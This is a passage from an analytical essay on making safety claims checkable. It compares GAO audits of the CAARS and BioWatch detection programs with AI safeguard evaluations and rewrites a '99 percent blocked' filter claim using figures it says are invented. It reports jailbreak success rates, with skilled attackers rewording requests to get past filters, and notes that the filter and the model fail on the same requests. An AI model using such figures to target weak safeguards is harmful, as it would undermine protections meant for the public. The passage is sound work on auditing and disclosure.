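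*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to report results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed, and the result with them shows how well they work. The gap between the two can vary greatly between models. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they substituted questions harmless enough to pass the safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on these questions, which tested chemistry knowledge related to weapons. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent.

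A developer could follow all these standards and still have poor evidence. The makers of the ASP radiation monitors rehearsed with the test materials in 2007, and a report could have listed every material, run and setting without revealing the rehearsal. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and pre-test commitments to separate records, such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance. A reader who sees only a completed card could miss a rehearsal. Results from tests with safeguards in place are similarly limited, because they cover only the attacks that someone tried.

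Long forms also discourage people from filling them in. Evaluation Cards take most of their information from existing sources and allow blank fields, which makes them easier to adopt. But the blank fields also let a developer leave out awkward details.

### Rewriting the CAARS sentence

In its budget request of early 2010, the Department of Homeland Security wrote, in GAO's paraphrase, that tests of the CAARS cargo scanner would lead to a cost-benefit analysis, then a prototype and a pilot deployment at a port. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office had already ruled out the analysis and no longer expected to deploy the machines. Using only facts from before the request, the department could have written:

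> As of January 2010, CAARS is a research program. In December 2007 the office cancelled its plans to buy and deploy the machines. Customs officials had said the machines would not fit in primary inspection lanes and would delay traffic, and the automatic detection software had not matured as expected. The office ended one of the three development contracts in March 2009 and began testing prototypes that autumn. One company's prototype completed its technology demonstration in December 2009, and testing continues. Nobody has tested a machine at a port. The office plans no cost-benefit analysis and does not expect to deploy the machines.

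An auditor could check this against the minutes of the customs meeting, the test logs and the contracts the office amended to remove the purchase. A real request would also have to explain what the new money was for.

The rewrite includes the completed demonstration, which is an achievement, but no general description of maturity. Medalia shows why such descriptions are risky. In February 2009 an executive at SAIC, which built that prototype, said the company was at the "near-production prototype stage" while it was still collecting data to develop the software. The description may have fit the hardware but not the software.

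The statement begins with a date because the new version would also have needed updating within months. The office finished its tests in March 2010, and by April SAIC had taken its test unit apart because it had no money to continue.

### Rewriting "blocks 99 percent of harmful requests"

In a recommendation on BioWatch, GAO asked for much the same information that a buyer needs about an AI filter: which attacks the system should detect, how likely it should be to detect them, how it performed in tests, and how uncertain the results were. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

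Suppose an AI developer advertises that its filter "blocks 99 percent of harmful requests". With invented figures, a version that an auditor could confirm might read:

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, an outside laboratory tested version 3.1 of our filter. The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons (99.0 percent; range 98.2 to 99.5). It also blocked 120 of 10,000 ordinary harmless requests (1.2 percent; range 1.0 to 1.4) and 45 of 500 harmless questions from working biologists (9 percent; range 7 to 12). The model gave harmful answers to 300 of the 1,000 weapons requests with the filter off and to 8 with it on. In a separate test, skilled attackers who could reword each request up to 50 times obtained a harmful answer for 12 of 50 requests (24 percent; range 14 to 37). All ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals. The laboratory wrote the requests and graded the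 answers. We paid for the work but did not see the requests beforehand. We will withdraw these figures if we change the model or the filter, if the filter blocks fewer than 98 percent of the weapons requests in a repeat test, or on 13 February 2027, whichever comes first.

The 99 percent figure remains, but it now applies only to one kind of harm and to people who ask only once. The 24 percent figure is more relevant to a buyer worried about determined attackers, as is the 9 percent figure to a biology laboratory.

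The filter and the model also seem to fail on the same requests, so together they give less protection than their separate results suggest. The filter let 10 weapons requests through, and the model answered 8 of them. With the filter off, the model answered only 30 percent of all the weapons requests, so if the two failed independently, it would have answered about 3 of the 10.

An auditor would need the requests, the model's answers, the grading rules and the contract with the laboratory. The auditor should also check how different the requests were from one another. If the laboratory had written 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 1,000 results would not be independent and the true ranges would be wider. The ranges do not cover new methods of attack, which is one reason the statement has an expiry date. The three-month limit is in the middle of the one to six months that GAO's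 experts suggested.

Few customers will read three paragraphs, so an advertisement could shorten the statement to "Blocked 990 of 1,000 weapons requests in November 2026 tests. Skilled attackers still succeeded with 12 of 50." The advertisement should link to the full statement.

### When candor has a cost

A manager who writes a statement that an auditor could confirm may lose funding to a rival who does not. Staged funding partly solves this problem. The funder pays for the next test and releases more money only if the results meet a condition that both sides agreed on in advance, so the manager has to justify one test rather than promise a finished system.

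The Department of Homeland Security used a similar approach when it considered adding devices to BioWatch that would trigger the collection of an air sample. According to GAO, the department cancelled the purchase early after a demonstration showed that the devices would not be cost-effective. This saved public money, but a manager whose program ended that way might not see the decision as a reward for honesty. Staged funding also works only if the funder is willing to stop and holds rival programs to the same rule.

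A program can continue after admitting that a technology is immature. A 2006 assessment found that all four original critical technologies in the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft were immature. The program had a mature backup for each, changed its list of critical technologies and continued. Its contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and GAO could not say what would have happened if the program had kept the original technologies.

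The other objection is that candid statements help attackers. This objection is stronger when attackers cannot test the system themselves. Anyone can send requests to a public chatbot, so an attacker would learn little from a published failure rate that they couldn't learn from a few days of trying. But a terrorist cannot easily test a city's air sensors, so a list of the germs the sensors miss would be very useful to them. Even for a chatbot, publishing the wording of a successful attack is much more dangerous than publishing the number of successes.

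A confidential annex can hold such details. When GAO reviewed BD21, it read an unclassified document on the threats and received a classified briefing from program officials. For AI, Bowen and colleagues propose that companies disclose at least whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, and that government institutes, working under strict security, test the model without safeguards. An annex can also be used to hide bad results, so the public statement should still include the error rates, the test conditions and the date.

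People without access to the annex have to rely on someone who has read it. An independent summary helps only if the developer cannot rewrite it. Evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research could write the summary, list the kinds of information they left out, and state whether any of it would change their conclusions.
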